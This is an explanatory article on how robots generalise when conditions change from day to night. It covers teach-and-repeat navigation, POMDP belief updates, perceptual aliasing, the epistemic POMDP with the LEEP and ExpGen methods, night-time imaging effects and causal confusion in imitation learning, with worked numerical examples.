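# How robots generalise from past experience when conditions change, as from day to night

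## What a robot observes and what it learns from

In robotics, generalisation means carrying out a task in conditions that differ from those of training. Outdoors, the most regular change in conditions is nightfall. For example, an operator might drive a patrol robot round a park path by remote control one afternoon, and the robot must then retrace the path alone that night, using a camera and a lamp. Roboticists call this arrangement teach-and-repeat.

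Krajník, Majer and colleagues (2017), in *Navigation without localisation*, built a robot of this kind that stores rather little. Whenever the operator changes the forward or turning speed, the robot saves the new speeds and the distance travelled so far. Every 0.2 m it also saves the features in its current camera image. These are points of strong contrast, such as the corner of a window or the fork of a branch, each saved with a short numerical description of the pixels around it. On the repeat run, the robot measures distance by odometry, from the turning of its wheels or tracks. It looks up the speeds and features saved for that distance and matches the old features to the new image. If most matched features have shifted 12 pixels to the right, the robot is pointing too far left and needs to turn right a little. Its turning speed is ω(d) − ακ, where ω(d) is the operator's turning speed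 at distance d, κ is the most common horizontal shift and α is a constant that the user sets.

The robot's sensors miss much of the park. They do not detect what lies behind a hedge, how slippery the next slope is, or whether the lamps round the corner work. They also do not measure the robot's position directly. The robot assumes that it stands at the start of the path and uses odometry to estimate how far it has moved from there, but the estimate becomes inaccurate when its tracks slip. It uses camera images to correct for this. When Krajník and colleagues switched off the visual correction on a loop of about 25 m, the robot drifted roughly a metre further from the path on every lap. The correction works only if the camera picks up at least some of the features from the teaching run.

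Night puts exactly that at risk. Krajník and colleagues did run their robot in the dark, with a 4,000-lumen searchlight, but on maps that they had also taught in the dark. Halodová, Dvořáková and colleagues (2026), in *Predictive and adaptive maps for long-term visual navigation in changing environments*, tried the harder case in the same small forest park. They stored a path as 32 local maps and collected 178 traversals over three months, or 5,696 images. A map left as it was on the day of teaching gave stable behaviour until the light changed a lot, as from day to night, and then navigation failed. (The paper's references stop at 2019, so this is evidence about an older generation of image features.)

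### State, belief and policy

The standard formal description of such a robot's problem is the partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains* (Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra, 1998) brought it from operations research into artificial intelligence, and *Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes (POMDPs) and Robotics* (Kurniawati, 2021) sets it out in six parts. The first three are sets of states, actions and observations. A state s covers whatever matters about the robot and its surroundings, such as the patrol robot's position and heading, the wet leaves and the closed gate. An action a is a motor command. An observation o is what the sensors deliver at one moment, here a camera image and an odometry reading. The transition function T(s, a, s′) gives the probability that action a leads from state s to state s′.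 The observation function Z(s′, a, o) gives the probability of receiving o on arriving in s′ after action a. The last part is a reward, a number for how good a state or action is for the task.

"Partially observable" means that several states can produce the same observation, so the robot cannot determine its state directly from its sensors. It therefore keeps a belief, which is a probability distribution over the possible states. A policy is a rule that picks an action for each belief, and the best policy has the highest expected total reward, with later rewards counting for less. *Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes in Robotics* (2022), a survey, defines a policy over the whole history of actions and observations. The two definitions are equivalent because, within the model, the belief retains everything in the history that matters for the next decision. Such a policy may include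 actions that serve only to gather information, such as turning to bring a landmark into view.

After every action and observation, the robot updates its belief by Bayes' rule:

b′(s′) = η · Z(s′, a, o) · Σₛ T(s, a, s′) b(s)

The sum predicts where the action has taken the robot, Z weights that prediction by the new observation, and η rescales the results to add up to one.

Suppose the patrol robot can be in only two places, at a bench or at the iron gate where the path ends. Its belief is 0.7 for the bench and 0.3 for the gate. It then tries to drive forward. If it is at the bench, it reaches the gate with probability 0.8, and its tracks slip and leave it at the bench with probability 0.2. If it is already at the gate, it can't go any further and stays there. The predicted probability that it is now at the gate is 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 1 = 0.86, which leaves 0.14 for the bench.

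Now the camera takes an image. In daylight, the image software finds vertical bars in 90% of images from the gate and, by mistake, in 20% of images from the bench. If it finds bars in this image, the weights are 0.86 × 0.9 = 0.774 for the gate and 0.14 × 0.2 = 0.028 for the bench. Dividing each by their sum, 0.802, gives a belief of 0.97 for the gate. If it finds none, the weights are 0.86 × 0.1 = 0.086 and 0.14 × 0.8 = 0.112, and the belief for the gate falls from the 0.86 suggested by odometry to 0.43.

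Few robots compute this sum over every possible state. Kurniawati recalls that most benchmark problems once had fewer than 30 states and still took the best algorithms hours to solve, and that the first approximate method to handle hundreds of states took around 50 hours on a problem with 870. Newer approximations do much better. The robot of Krajník and colleagues keeps a single estimate of the distance travelled instead of a distribution. The POMDP is therefore best read as a description of the problem, which a robot may solve well, roughly or hardly at all.

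### Places that look alike

Suppose a park has two identical iron gates, and the robot assigns a probability of 0.5 to being at each. When its camera detects bars, the robot multiplies both probabilities by 0.9, and rescaling returns them to 0.5. More images of the bars would not change them. Lajoie, Hu and colleagues (2018), in *Modeling Perceptual Aliasing in SLAM via Discrete-Continuous Graphical Models*, call this perceptual aliasing, which means that different places produce similar sensor readings. They count it among the main causes of failure in robots that build a map and locate themselves in it at the same time.

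Moving can help a robot tell apart places that look the same. *Markov Localization for Mobile Robots in Dynamic Environments* (2011) gives the classic example of a robot in a corridor that doesn't know where it is. When it senses a door, it raises the probability that it is beside each door and lowers the probability that it is anywhere else, though not to zero, because sensors make errors. The robot then moves, shifts these probabilities to match its movement, and senses a second door, which reveals its position. If the doors are at 0, 3 and 10 m, for example, a robot that drives 3 m forward between two door sightings must have gone from the first door to the second, because no other pair of doors is 3 m apart.

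The same mechanism is still useful with modern learned image descriptors. In visual place recognition, a program finds which stored image shows the same place as the current camera image. *Topometric Autonomous Vehicle Localization by Combining Visual Embeddings and Feed-Forward 3D Models* (Quemada-Torres, Jaenal and colleagues, 2026) compares a system that treats each image on its own with one that carries a belief along the route, in the form of 200 sample positions. One test used a stretch of an indoor recording where the window blinds hung differently from those in the map, and none of the nine best-matching stored images came from the right place. The single-image system repeatedly jumped to a look-alike location, while the one with a belief stayed close to the true position. The researchers chose this stretch because retrieval failed there, though they did so before running their own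 method, so the test shows how the mechanism works but doesn't show how often it is needed. Their results on 4Seasons, a set of outdoor driving recordings, show the trade-off better. The single-image system had a smaller median error (0.14 m against 0.17 m) but a larger mean error (1.40 m against 0.27 m). It was slightly more precise on a typical frame but occasionally very wrong, which is worse for a moving machine than a slightly larger typical error.

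A belief does not solve aliasing, however, because errors from aliasing tend to be consistent with one another, as Lajoie and colleagues point out. If a robot mistakes its place in a row of identical lamp posts by one post, it will still find every following post where it expects one, and it will grow more confident in the wrong position. *Change-Robust Online Topological Memory for Long-Term Relocalization and Semantic Navigation* (2026) reports that all the methods tested on a benchmark for such cases, including its own, had low accuracy when another place looked very similar to the true one. Darkness probably makes aliasing worse. On the unlit stretches of the Czech path, the camera recorded only what the searchlight reached, and two trees on a lawn are harder to tell apart when the buildings behind them can't be seen.

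### What past experience has to supply

The worked example assumed probabilities of 0.8 for a successful move and 0.9 for observing bars at the gate. A real robot gets such numbers from its designers or from data. When a neural network maps images straight to steering commands, its weights encode the same knowledge. In either case, this knowledge comes from past experience. The POMDP allows for noisy observations and uncertain outcomes but treats T and Z as known. Maris Galesloot points this out in *Learning robust controllers that work across many partially observable environments* (Robohub, 2025) and adds that a controller designed for one such model does not carry over to a changed one.

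It is also impossible to collect enough experience to cover every case. Six kinds of light on the park path (low sun, high sun, overcast, dusk, dark with lamps, dark without), five kinds of weather and four seasons make 120 combinations. If a bicycle, a bin or a person may or may not be standing at each of ten spots along the path, there are also 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible arrangements, and one lap in every combination would take 122,880 laps. At the rate of about two laps a day that Halodová and colleagues managed, this would take some 170 years. Finer distinctions multiply the total again, and nobody can choose the weather. The robot will therefore always be acting in cases that differ, slightly or greatly, from the ones it has stored. A limited sample also leaves it uncertain about its model as well as its position.

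An assumption about probability normally justifies generalising from stored cases to new ones. Each training pair (x, y) consists of an input x, such as a camera image, and the correct output y, such as a steering correction. Standard machine learning assumes that these pairs are drawn independently from one distribution, P_train, and that the pairs in deployment come from an identical distribution, P_test. If so, a model's average error on examples held back from training is a fair estimate of its average error in deployment. Sinha, Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *A System-Level View on Out-of-Distribution Data in Robotics*, call the assumption "often unrealistic". Even independence is doubtful for a robot, since each camera frame closely resembles the one before.

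The example of the bench and the gate shows what happens when the assumption fails. Suppose that at night the lamp makes the bars visible in only 30% of images from the gate, and everything else stays the same. If the camera finds no bars, a robot using the correct night-time figure has a belief of 0.84 that it is at the gate. A robot still using the outdated daytime figure of 0.9 calculates correctly but arrives at 0.43, so it concludes that it is more likely at the bench.

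### Kinds of shift

Any difference between P_train and P_test is a distribution shift. Robot arms that learned to fold and wash up in a laboratory face a distribution shift as soon as they enter people's homes, where the rooms, objects and tasks all differ. Narrower terms identify which part of the distribution has changed.

In a covariate shift, how often each input occurs, p(x), changes, but the relation from input to correct output, p(y | x), does not. Sinha and colleagues give the example of a delivery drone that flies at night with a vision model trained on daytime images, though whether nightfall leaves that relation unchanged is open to dispute. When the definition holds, the textbook remedy is to count each training example p_test(x)/p_train(x) times. If 10 of 1,000 training images show night and the robot will spend half its working life in the dark, each night image counts 50 times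 and each day image about half a time. This is correct in theory, but half the total weight then rests on ten images. The remedy can't be used when the training set has no night images, as with the patrol robot.

In label shift, the correct outputs change in frequency, so p(y) differs, while p(x | y), the way each kind of thing looks, stays the same. This can happen when a pedestrian detector is moved to a country with more people on the streets. Suppose that in both countries it raises an alarm on 90% of frames with a pedestrian and on 5% of frames without. If 2% of frames contain a pedestrian in the first country and 20% in the second, 27% of its alarms are correct in the first and 82% in the second.

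Concept shift is a change in p(y | x), so that the same input now calls for a different output. (Label shift also changes p(y | x), but only because it changes how often each output occurs.) A drone may learn how it moves in response to each motor command, but as its motors wear out, the same command produces less thrust, until the learned model is dangerously wrong. Sinha and colleagues trace some concept shifts to important features that the model does not observe, which is a form of partial observability. Motor wear is part of the state. If a sensor measured it and the training data covered both new and worn motors, the same decline would be a covariate shift, because wear would be another input, and its high values would have become more common. The type of shift a robot faces therefore depends partly on what it can sense.

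*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), by Dario Amodei and colleagues, introduced distribution shift to the AI safety literature as one of five research problems related to accidents. They gave the example of a cleaning robot that learns to use harsh cleaning materials on factory floors and then causes harm by using them in an office. They considered this a safety problem because a learning system can perform badly on unfamiliar data and still rate its own performance as good. They therefore called for systems that perform well under new conditions and for systems that detect when they are performing badly. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017) included distribution shift in a set of test problems for learning agents.

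## Why limited experience leaves the robot unsure which world it is in

A patrol robot that has driven its path only by day has recordings that fit many different accounts of what the path is like at night. Even perfect sensors would not tell it in advance which account is right. Ghosh, Rahme and colleagues (2021), in *Why Generalization in RL is Difficult*, showed that this kind of ignorance makes a task partially observable even when the robot can observe its whole state. ("RL" is reinforcement learning, in which a program learns a policy by trial and error from rewards.)

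Ghosh and colleagues give the example of a guessing game in which an agent, meaning any program or robot that acts, sees a picture and guesses its label. The agent loses one point for each wrong guess and must then guess again at the same picture. They trained an agent on 10,000 pictures of clothes and ended each round after at most 20 guesses. The picture is in full view and has only one correct label, so with unlimited training pictures the best policy would be to name that label straight away. With 10,000, the agent still learns to name whichever label it rates most likely, and on new pictures that label is sometimes wrong. The picture doesn't change after a wrong guess, so a policy that depends only on the picture repeats the error until the round ends.

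In a shorter article, also called *Why generalization in RL is difficult* (2021), Ghosh describes the same failure in a maze that the agent sees from above. If the policy steers the agent into a wall, the agent stays where it is, sees the same view and steers into the wall again. An agent with a memory could remember that the move had failed and try another. An agent that chose its moves partly at random would also escape eventually.

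Ordinary image classification doesn't have this problem because the program answers only once. The most likely label is then the best answer, and neither memory nor randomness could improve on it.

### The epistemic POMDP

Let D be the training data and M a possible environment, with its own transition probabilities and rewards. Each M is a Markov decision process, or MDP, which is a POMDP whose state the agent observes completely. Bayes' rule gives the posterior probability of each environment:

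P(M | D) ∝ P(D | M) · P(M)

P(M) is the prior, the probability of environment M before any data, and P(D | M) is the probability that M would have produced the training data D. A finite training set usually leaves many environments with some posterior probability, because they agree on everything in D and differ in situations D does not cover.

Ghosh and colleagues use this posterior to define an imaginary task, the epistemic POMDP. At the start of each run, chance picks an environment M with probability P(M | D), and the agent acts in it until the run ends. The agent observes the state s inside M but does not observe M itself. The full state is therefore the pair (M, s), half of which is hidden. A policy π that earns an expected return (total reward) of J_M(π) in environment M earns this much overall:

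J(π) = Σ_M P(M | D) · J_M(π)

"Epistemic" means "to do with knowledge". *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (2025) notes that the formulation assumes a single real environment, so the uncertainty comes entirely from gaps in the agent's knowledge. Here, the robot has incomplete data about a single park.

The central result is that, if the prior is well specified, a policy's expected return in deployment, given D, equals its expected return in the epistemic POMDP. A policy therefore generalises as well as possible, in the Bayesian sense, if and only if it is optimal in the epistemic POMDP. The two returns are equal because anyone who accepts the prior and has seen D should weight the possible real environments by P(M | D), as the formula for J(π) does.

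In Bayesian terms, a robot that is unsure which world it is in faces a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), even if each possible world is an ordinary MDP. Every ordinary MDP has an optimal policy that is deterministic and needs no memory, and standard reinforcement learning searches for such a policy. In a POMDP, the best policy generally depends on the history of observations and actions, and the best policy without memory may have to be random. An algorithm that assumes its training environments are the only ones it will face is therefore searching for the wrong kind of policy.

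### Two gaps in a hedge

Suppose the patrol robot reaches a hedge with two gaps that look the same by lamplight. One has an open gate, and the other ends at a fence. Given the robot's past data, the gate is in the left gap with probability 0.6 and in the right gap with probability 0.4. If the robot drives into the wrong gap, it uses up one try and backs out to where it started.

A robot that always tries left gets through at once in 60% of cases and never in the other 40%. More data would make these failures rarer, but even if the probability for the left gap rose to 0.99, the robot would still be stuck forever in 1% of cases. Ghosh and colleagues prove more generally that a policy that is optimal in most of the possible environments can still generalise badly.

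A robot that remembers nothing and chooses at random on each try, going left with probability q, needs 1/q tries on average if the gate is on the left and 1/(1 − q) if it is on the right. The overall average is therefore 0.6/q + 0.4/(1 − q). This is lowest when the probabilities of going left and right are in the ratio √0.6 to √0.4, which makes q about 0.55 and the average about 1.98 tries. The same square-root rule gives the best memoryless policy in the guessing game.

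A robot with memory can try left first, then right if left fails. It needs one try in 60% of cases and two in the other 40%, an average of 1.4. The equivalent in the guessing game is to guess the labels in order, from most to least likely.

The robot might also gather information before it tries either side. Suppose it can make a detour to a spot from which its lamp lights up the gate, and the detour counts as c tries. The robot then always needs 1 + c tries, which is fewer than the average of 1.4 without the detour if c is below 0.4. A robot that already knew where the gate was would never make this detour. The best policy under uncertainty can thus include an action that would be a mistake in every possible environment. Ghosh and colleagues also prove this in general. Training for maximum reward in any one of those environments would teach the robot to skip the detour.

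Many training methods already add some randomness to a policy, but a fixed amount works poorly because the right amount depends on how uncertain the robot is at each place. If the robot normally goes left and picks a gap at random one time in ten, it goes right on only 5% of tries. It then takes 20 tries on average to get through a gate on the right, and 8.6 overall. Increasing the randomness everywhere would make the robot choose the wrong side more often at gaps it knows well. Ghosh and colleagues show that methods which ignore the robot's uncertainty can do arbitrarily badly.

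### LEEP, an approximation

Nobody can compute a posterior over whole environments from camera images, so Ghosh and colleagues proposed a rough substitute called LEEP (Linked Ensembles for the Epistemic POMDP). LEEP draws several new sets at random from the original training levels, such as 200 mazes. It draws with replacement, so some mazes appear more than once in a given set and about a third are missing. Each set represents one version of the world consistent with the data, and LEEP trains a separate policy on each.

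LEEP combines the policies by giving each action the highest probability that any of them gives it, then rescaling the results to add up to one. If one policy goes left with probability 0.9 and another with probability 0.2, the highest values are 0.9 for left and 0.8 for right, which become 0.53 and 0.47. If both go left with probability 0.9, the combined policy does too. The combined policy therefore acts more randomly where the individual policies disagree. Training also penalises each policy for differing from the combined one, because the guarantee on the combined policy's return weakens as the individual policies diverge.

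Ghosh and colleagues tested LEEP on Procgen, a set of 16 computer games whose levels are generated by a program. They chose four games in which earlier agents had done much worse on new levels than on training levels. They trained four policies on 200 levels of each game and tested on the full range of levels. They compared LEEP with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm that LEEP also uses to train its policies. Over five runs, LEEP scored higher on new levels in Maze, Heist and Dodgeball and about the same in BigFish. With only 50 training mazes, PPO's score on new mazes fell during training until it was below the untrained policy's, and LEEP avoided this decline. An ensemble without the penalty did better than PPO but not as well as LEEP.

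In the thesis *Learning Algorithms for Intelligent Agents and Mechanisms* (2022), Rahme acknowledges that LEEP is a crude approximation. Four policies represent only four of the many environments that fit the data, and the method may be hard to scale up to a better approximation.

### What later work found

Zisselman, Lavie and colleagues (2023), in *Explore to Generalize in Zero-Shot RL*, tested LEEP on all 16 games using its original code. LEEP again beat PPO on new levels of Maze (6.6 against 5.6, where solving every maze scores 10) and Heist (4.5 against 2.4). It also beat PPO in BigFish, but its average score was lower in the other 13 games. Some of those differences were tiny, but in some games LEEP had barely learned to play. In Miner, for example, it scored 1.9 even on its training levels, where PPO scored 11.3. These results are stronger evidence against LEEP as a general-purpose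 algorithm than against the argument behind it.

The argument seems to explain only part of the problem. In BigFish, a method that learns to ignore irrelevant features of a level scored 18.5 on new levels, against 4.9 for LEEP. Much of the difficulty there was in recognising familiar things when their appearance changed, and trying several actions is a slow way to deal with that.

Zisselman and colleagues accepted the epistemic POMDP and changed how the agent explores. Their algorithm, ExpGen, trains ten policies to earn reward and one more, with a memory, to visit as many different places as possible. In a new maze, the agent takes an action if at least six of the ten reward-seeking policies choose it. Otherwise it follows the exploring policy for a random number of steps and then checks again. The table gives their average Maze scores after training on 200 mazes.

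| Method | Training mazes | New mazes |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 9.1 | 5.6 |
| PPO with memory | 9.5 | 5.4 |
| Ensemble, random action on disagreement | 9.3 | 6.2 |
| LEEP | 9.4 | 6.6 |
| ExpGen | 9.6 | 8.2 |

All five methods did well on the training mazes. On new mazes, random actions helped a little and purposeful exploration helped much more, presumably because random steps tend to cancel out and leave the agent near where it started. The ability to explore also carried over well, with the exploring policy's own score only 1.7% lower in new mazes than in training, compared with 38.8% lower for a policy trained for reward.

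Memory alone did not help in the table, although it was the best remedy at the hedge. Another experiment by the same group suggests why. They trained an agent with memory on 128 mazes in which it could see its own position but not the walls or the goal. It solved 85% of the training mazes but did no better than random movement in new ones. It had memorised its routes through the training mazes and used its memory to work out which of the 128 it was in. An agent learns to use memory for elimination and recovery only if its training rewards that, and training on a small set of mazes rewards recognising them instead.

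That leaves open whether an agent can manage without memory at all. *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (2026) gives a proof that it can't when hidden conditions call for different actions at the same observation: the memory of any near-optimal agent must then distinguish those conditions. Jeen, Bewley and Cullen (2025), in *Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning Under Partial Observability*, add experimental support from simulated walking and running bodies. They trained agents on data from bodies with 0.5 and 1.5 times the usual mass and damping and tested them at 1 and 2 times, without telling the agents about the change. Agents with memory did better than agents without it. (Robots that infer such changes from their recent movements use the same principle.)

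Exploring during training reduces this uncertainty because wider experience rules out more of the possible environments. *On the Importance of Exploration for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) reports strong results on the game benchmarks Procgen and Crafter from an agent that seeks out states it is uncertain about while it trains. A patrol robot could do something similar by deliberately leaving the taught path and finding its way back. However, all the scores in this section come from games and simulations, where a failed attempt wastes only time.

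### Where the argument stops helping

The equivalence assumes a well-specified prior, which must at least give the true environment some probability. Suppose someone has locked the gate for the night. The robot tries left, fails and becomes certain that the gate is on the right. It then tries right and fails again, so neither environment fits what has happened. Bayes' rule can't lead the robot to the true environment, because it can't raise a probability from zero. If the designers had given "neither gap is open" a prior probability of 0.05, the robot could have concluded after two tries that it should turn back. But they would have had to think of that possibility, or include a general one such as "something else is wrong".

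A milder version of the problem remains when the true environment has some probability. The policy is guaranteed to be best only on average across possible environments, weighted by their posterior probabilities. If the prior makes a very dark path unlikely, the policy that is best on average may do badly on that path.

The second assumption is that the robot can compute the posterior. Ghosh accepts that this cannot be done exactly in most interesting problems, and LEEP's substitute has a weakness when a robot encounters its first night. LEEP draws all its training sets from the same recordings. If those recordings all show daytime, the four policies trained on them may agree on the same wrong turn in the dark, and the robot would then take it with confidence.

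The benefits of memory and randomness also depend on the robot surviving its errors. If a ditch replaces the fence, one wrong choice ends the run. A robot that goes left first then gets through 60% of the time, and its plan to try right afterwards is useless. The random policy that was best among memoryless ones now succeeds about 51% of the time (0.55 × 0.6 + 0.45 × 0.4), which is worse than always going left. The detour to light up the gate becomes far more valuable because it is the only option that always avoids the ditch. The epistemic POMDP can represent all this if the model includes ditches and gives falling into one a large negative reward, but a robot that has never met a ditch can't learn about them by falling in. Zisselman and colleagues give a similar warning about ExpGen and suggest that, where a wrong action could be disastrous, the agent should also estimate how bad each action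 might be before it explores.

Finally, the robot must detect that it has failed. In the maze this is easy, because the next view shows that the agent hasn't moved. A tracked robot pressing against a fence in the dark may slip, and its odometry then records forward movement. If it detects only one failed try in ten and otherwise drives at the left gap again, the plan of trying left and then right takes 5 tries on average instead of 1.4. Choosing a gap at random each time, with no memory, would take 1.98 tries on average.

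## How the meaning of visual features changes between day and night

A robot trained only on daytime recordings can take a wrong turn in the dark with full confidence, partly because nightfall changes the features in its camera images. Some features vanish, such as the texture of bark, and new ones appear, such as lit windows. Others remain but no longer indicate the same thing. This change in meaning is the hardest to notice, because the robot still finds the features it is looking for.

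### Features that vanish

A camera measures light by counting photons, and the count varies randomly by about its square root. A pixel that collects 10,000 photons in daylight varies by about 1%, while one that collects 100 at dusk varies by about 10%. A strip of moss 5% darker than the bark beside it therefore stands out in daylight, but at dusk the difference is smaller than the random variation.

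A longer exposure lets the camera collect more light, but anything that moves across the image smears. If the patrol robot turns at 0.5 radians (29°) per second and its camera has a focal length of 600 pixels, points near the centre of the image move at 300 pixels per second. A daytime exposure of 2 milliseconds smears each point over 0.6 pixels, and a night exposure of 40 milliseconds smears it over 12. That is wider than many of the image patches that robots use as landmarks, which are often only about 10 by 10 pixels (Nelson, Churchill and colleagues, *From Dusk till Dawn*). Liu, Zuo and colleagues point out in *MBA-VO* that even fairly slow camera movements can cause blur in low light.

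Bright lamps in a dark scene make it even harder to choose an exposure. A long exposure brings out the dim background but turns the lamps into spreading white blobs, while a short one keeps the lamps compact but leaves the background black. Nelson and colleagues call this a dilemma because either choice can add noise and lose information. One response is to add cameras. *Towards Robust Visual Odometry with a Multi-Camera System* reports that a single stereo pair fails easily at night for lack of features, and that several cameras estimate the robot's motion more robustly.

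### Features that appear

Street lamps, lit windows, oncoming headlamps and reflections add bright shapes that are missing from a map made in the afternoon, and a robot may match one of them to an unrelated daytime feature. Lamps make good landmarks, however, if the map was also made at night. Nelson and colleagues mapped the lights along city streets and used them to locate a vehicle over 12 km of night driving, in situations where their system based on small image patches failed. They discarded lights whose estimated positions were inconsistent, as those of moving headlamps usually are. They also used the size of each light in the image, because a lamp covers roughly a quarter of the area when it is twice as far away.

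By day, most outdoor light comes from the sun, so the lighting changes slowly. At night, headlamps and lamp posts can change it drastically from one camera frame to the next, according to *When the Sun Goes Down* (2022).

The robot's lamp adds shadows that move as the robot drives. If the lamp is 0.3 m above the ground, a stone 0.1 m high and 3 m ahead casts a shadow 1.5 m long. The last 0.9 m of that shadow is visible over the stone to a camera 0.6 m above the ground. When the robot is 1.5 m from the stone, the shadow is 0.75 m long, so its far edge has moved 0.75 m towards the stone. A robot that treats the edge as a fixed landmark will misjudge its own movement. If the lamp is right beside the camera, the stone hides nearly all of its shadow from view.

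### Features that persist but indicate something else

By day, a gap in a hedge is brighter than the leaves around it because the sky shows through. At night, under a headlamp, the gap is darker because the leaves reflect the light and the gap reflects almost none. The edge between gap and leaves is visible in both cases, but a robot that learned by day to steer towards the brighter side would drive into the hedge at night.

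More often a feature keeps its general meaning but becomes stronger or weaker evidence. Suppose the patrol robot has to avoid holes, which lie in 2% of the sections of its path. The holes expose wet soil, so they look dark in 90% of images in any light. Sound sections look dark in 18% of images by day, because trees and benches cast shadows on them. At night, the lamp beside the camera leaves few shadows in view, and sound sections look dark in only 2% of images. The table gives the result for 10,000 sections, of which 200 have holes. (All the figures are illustrative.)

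| | Day | Night, with headlamp |
|---|---|---|
| Holes that look dark | 180 | 180 |
| Sound sections that look dark | 1,764 | 196 |
| All dark patches | 1,944 | 376 |
| Probability that a dark patch is a hole | 9% | 48% |

Holes are as common at night as by day and look the same. But at night a dark patch is stronger evidence of a hole, because most of the harmless things that cause dark patches by day are absent.

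The difference between day and night can change what the robot should do. Suppose that a detour round a dark patch adds one minute and driving into a hole delays the robot by five. The detour is then worthwhile if the probability of a hole is above 20%. By day, the robot should drive on, for an average delay of 0.46 minutes per dark patch. At night, driving on would delay it by 2.4 minutes on average, so it should take the detour.

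A neural network's features also shift when the light changes. *Zero-Shot Day-Night Domain Adaptation with a Physics Prior* (Lengyel, Garg and colleagues, 2021) trained an image classifier on computer-generated pictures of ten kinds of object in normal light, then tested it on pictures of the same kinds of object in dimmer light. The average values of the network's features shifted in every layer. Each layer had learned to work with the values that normal light produces, so its output became less reliable in dim light.

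### Covariate shift or concept shift?

Sinha and colleagues treat nightfall as a covariate shift, which leaves the relation between input and correct output unchanged. The same dark patch, however, has a 9% chance of being a hole by day and a 48% chance at night, which seems to contradict this. Whether the relation changes depends on whether the light is part of the input.

A dark patch has a 9% chance of being a hole by day and a 48% chance under the headlamp. If the robot's input includes both the patch and the light, it has two separate probabilities to learn, and neither changes at nightfall. Dark patches under the headlamp only become more common, which is covariate shift. If the input is the patch alone, the probability that a dark patch is a hole rises from 9% to 48% at nightfall, which is concept shift.

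More data would not solve the problem for a robot whose input does not include the lighting. If half its training data came from the day and half from the night, it would learn that a dark patch has a 16% chance of being a hole, which is too high for the day and much too low for the night. Since this is below the 20% threshold, the robot would drive on both day and night.

A whole camera image usually shows whether it is night, so a network that receives the whole image also receives information about the light level. The example in Sinha and colleagues involves a vision model of this kind. For such a model, covariate shift is a fair description of the change from day to night, as long as nothing outside the image affects the correct answer. The description no longer fits if an earlier step removes information about the light level. Automatic exposure partly does this by brightening dark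 scenes, and so do image descriptors trained to ignore light.

As with the drone's worn motors, an extra input can turn the concept shift into a covariate shift. For the patrol robot, a single number recording whether the lamp is on would be enough, but the robot would still need some experience with the lamp on to learn the 48% figure.

### Importance weighting

The textbook remedy for covariate shift, which gives each training example a weight, rests on a simple identity. If L(x) is the model's average loss on input x, then

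Σₓ p_test(x) · L(x) = Σₓ p_train(x) · [p_test(x) / p_train(x)] · L(x)

The left side is the loss in deployment, which the designers want to know, and the right side is an average over training inputs, which they have. The ratio in square brackets is the weight. The identity holds only if every input that occurs in deployment also had some chance of occurring in training. Otherwise p_train(x) is zero for some of those inputs and the ratio is undefined.

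For example, if a robot will spend half its time in the dark and its model is wrong on 5% of day images and 40% of night images, its true error rate is 22.5%. If all its training images come from the day, each has a weight of 0.5 and the weighted estimate is 2.5%. Rescaling the weights to average one brings the estimate back to 5%, the error rate by day. Neither estimate reflects the 40% error rate at night, because the training data contains no night images.

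With only a few night images, the calculation is possible but unreliable. A common way to measure how much data a weighted set amounts to is to divide the square of the sum of the weights by the sum of their squares. For the earlier example of 10 night images among 1,000, this gives about 40, so the weighted set is roughly as informative as 40 equally weighted images.

Leaving the light out of the input would avoid the problem of missing inputs, since dark patches occur both by day and at night. They make up 19.4% of sections by day and 3.8% at night, so each daytime example of a dark patch would get a weight of 0.19. But holes and shadows would both get this weight, so holes would still make up 9% of the dark patches. A robot with only daytime data therefore fails with either choice of input, because it has no examples of night if the light is included, and its examples give the wrong answer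 if the light is left out.

### How training favours misleading features

Many robots learn by behavioural cloning, in which a program trains on recordings of an expert to predict the expert's action from each observation. The program can learn to rely on any feature that improves its predictions, even one that had nothing to do with the expert's decision. De Haan, Jayaraman and Levine (2019), in *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*, give the example of a car with a dashboard light that comes on when the driver brakes. A network trained on images that include the dashboard can learn to brake when the light is on. It predicts the recorded actions well, but when it drives the car itself it never starts to brake, because the light comes on only after braking has begun. De Haan and colleagues call this causal misidentification, now better known as causal confusion.

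They tested the idea in several simulated tasks, including the computer game Pong. They trained two networks of the same design on the same expert games. One received the normal screen, and the other received the screen with a small number in the corner showing the player's previous action. The network with the number predicted expert actions better on recordings it had not trained on, but scored worse when it played. Players often repeat their last action, so copying it is a good way to predict the next one. But when the network plays, the last action is its own, so copying it repeats the network's mistakes.

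Such numbers on a screen are artificial, but memory has a similar effect in driving. de Haan and colleagues reproduce results from Dequan Wang and colleagues, who trained networks to drive in the realistic video game GTA V. A network that also received the car's past positions predicted held-out recordings better than one without them. When driving, however, it covered about half the distance and had nearly twice as many collisions as the other network. A robot with partial observations often needs memory, but memory also lets it copy its own past actions. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) describes this copying as widespread.

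The same thing can happen to the patrol robot if it learns to steer from recordings. Suppose the operator always steers round a bench in the afternoon, when the bench's shadow lies across the path. The operator turns because of the bench, but the shadow has a strong outline and appears at the same moment, so the network may learn to turn at the shadow. Test recordings from the same afternoons would not reveal the error, since they contain the shadow too. At night the shadow is gone, and the robot may drive into the bench. Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning*, describe the general pattern as low error on recorded data and poor performance once the policy is in control.

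de Haan and colleagues argue that a policy is as robust as possible to changes in its inputs if it relies only on the true causes of the expert's actions. Recordings alone generally cannot reveal which features those are, so their method experiments. It trains one network that can work with any subset of the features, tries out different subsets in the task, and keeps those that earn the most reward. In Pong, the method described each screen with 30 numbers, which gives 2³⁰ or about a billion subsets. It therefore scored each number separately instead of trying every combination, and it recovered the performance lost to the extra number on the screen. They had validated it only in fairly simple simulations where they had added the misleading feature themselves.

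This approach also assumes that the causes of the expert's actions are among the observed features, which limits its use for a robot at night. In the dark patch example, the operator steers to avoid a hole, but the camera records only the dark soil, which is an effect of the hole. The robot therefore cannot find the cause by choosing among image features. It has to infer the hole from the dark patch, and that inference depends on the light.

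### Recognition regret and decision regret

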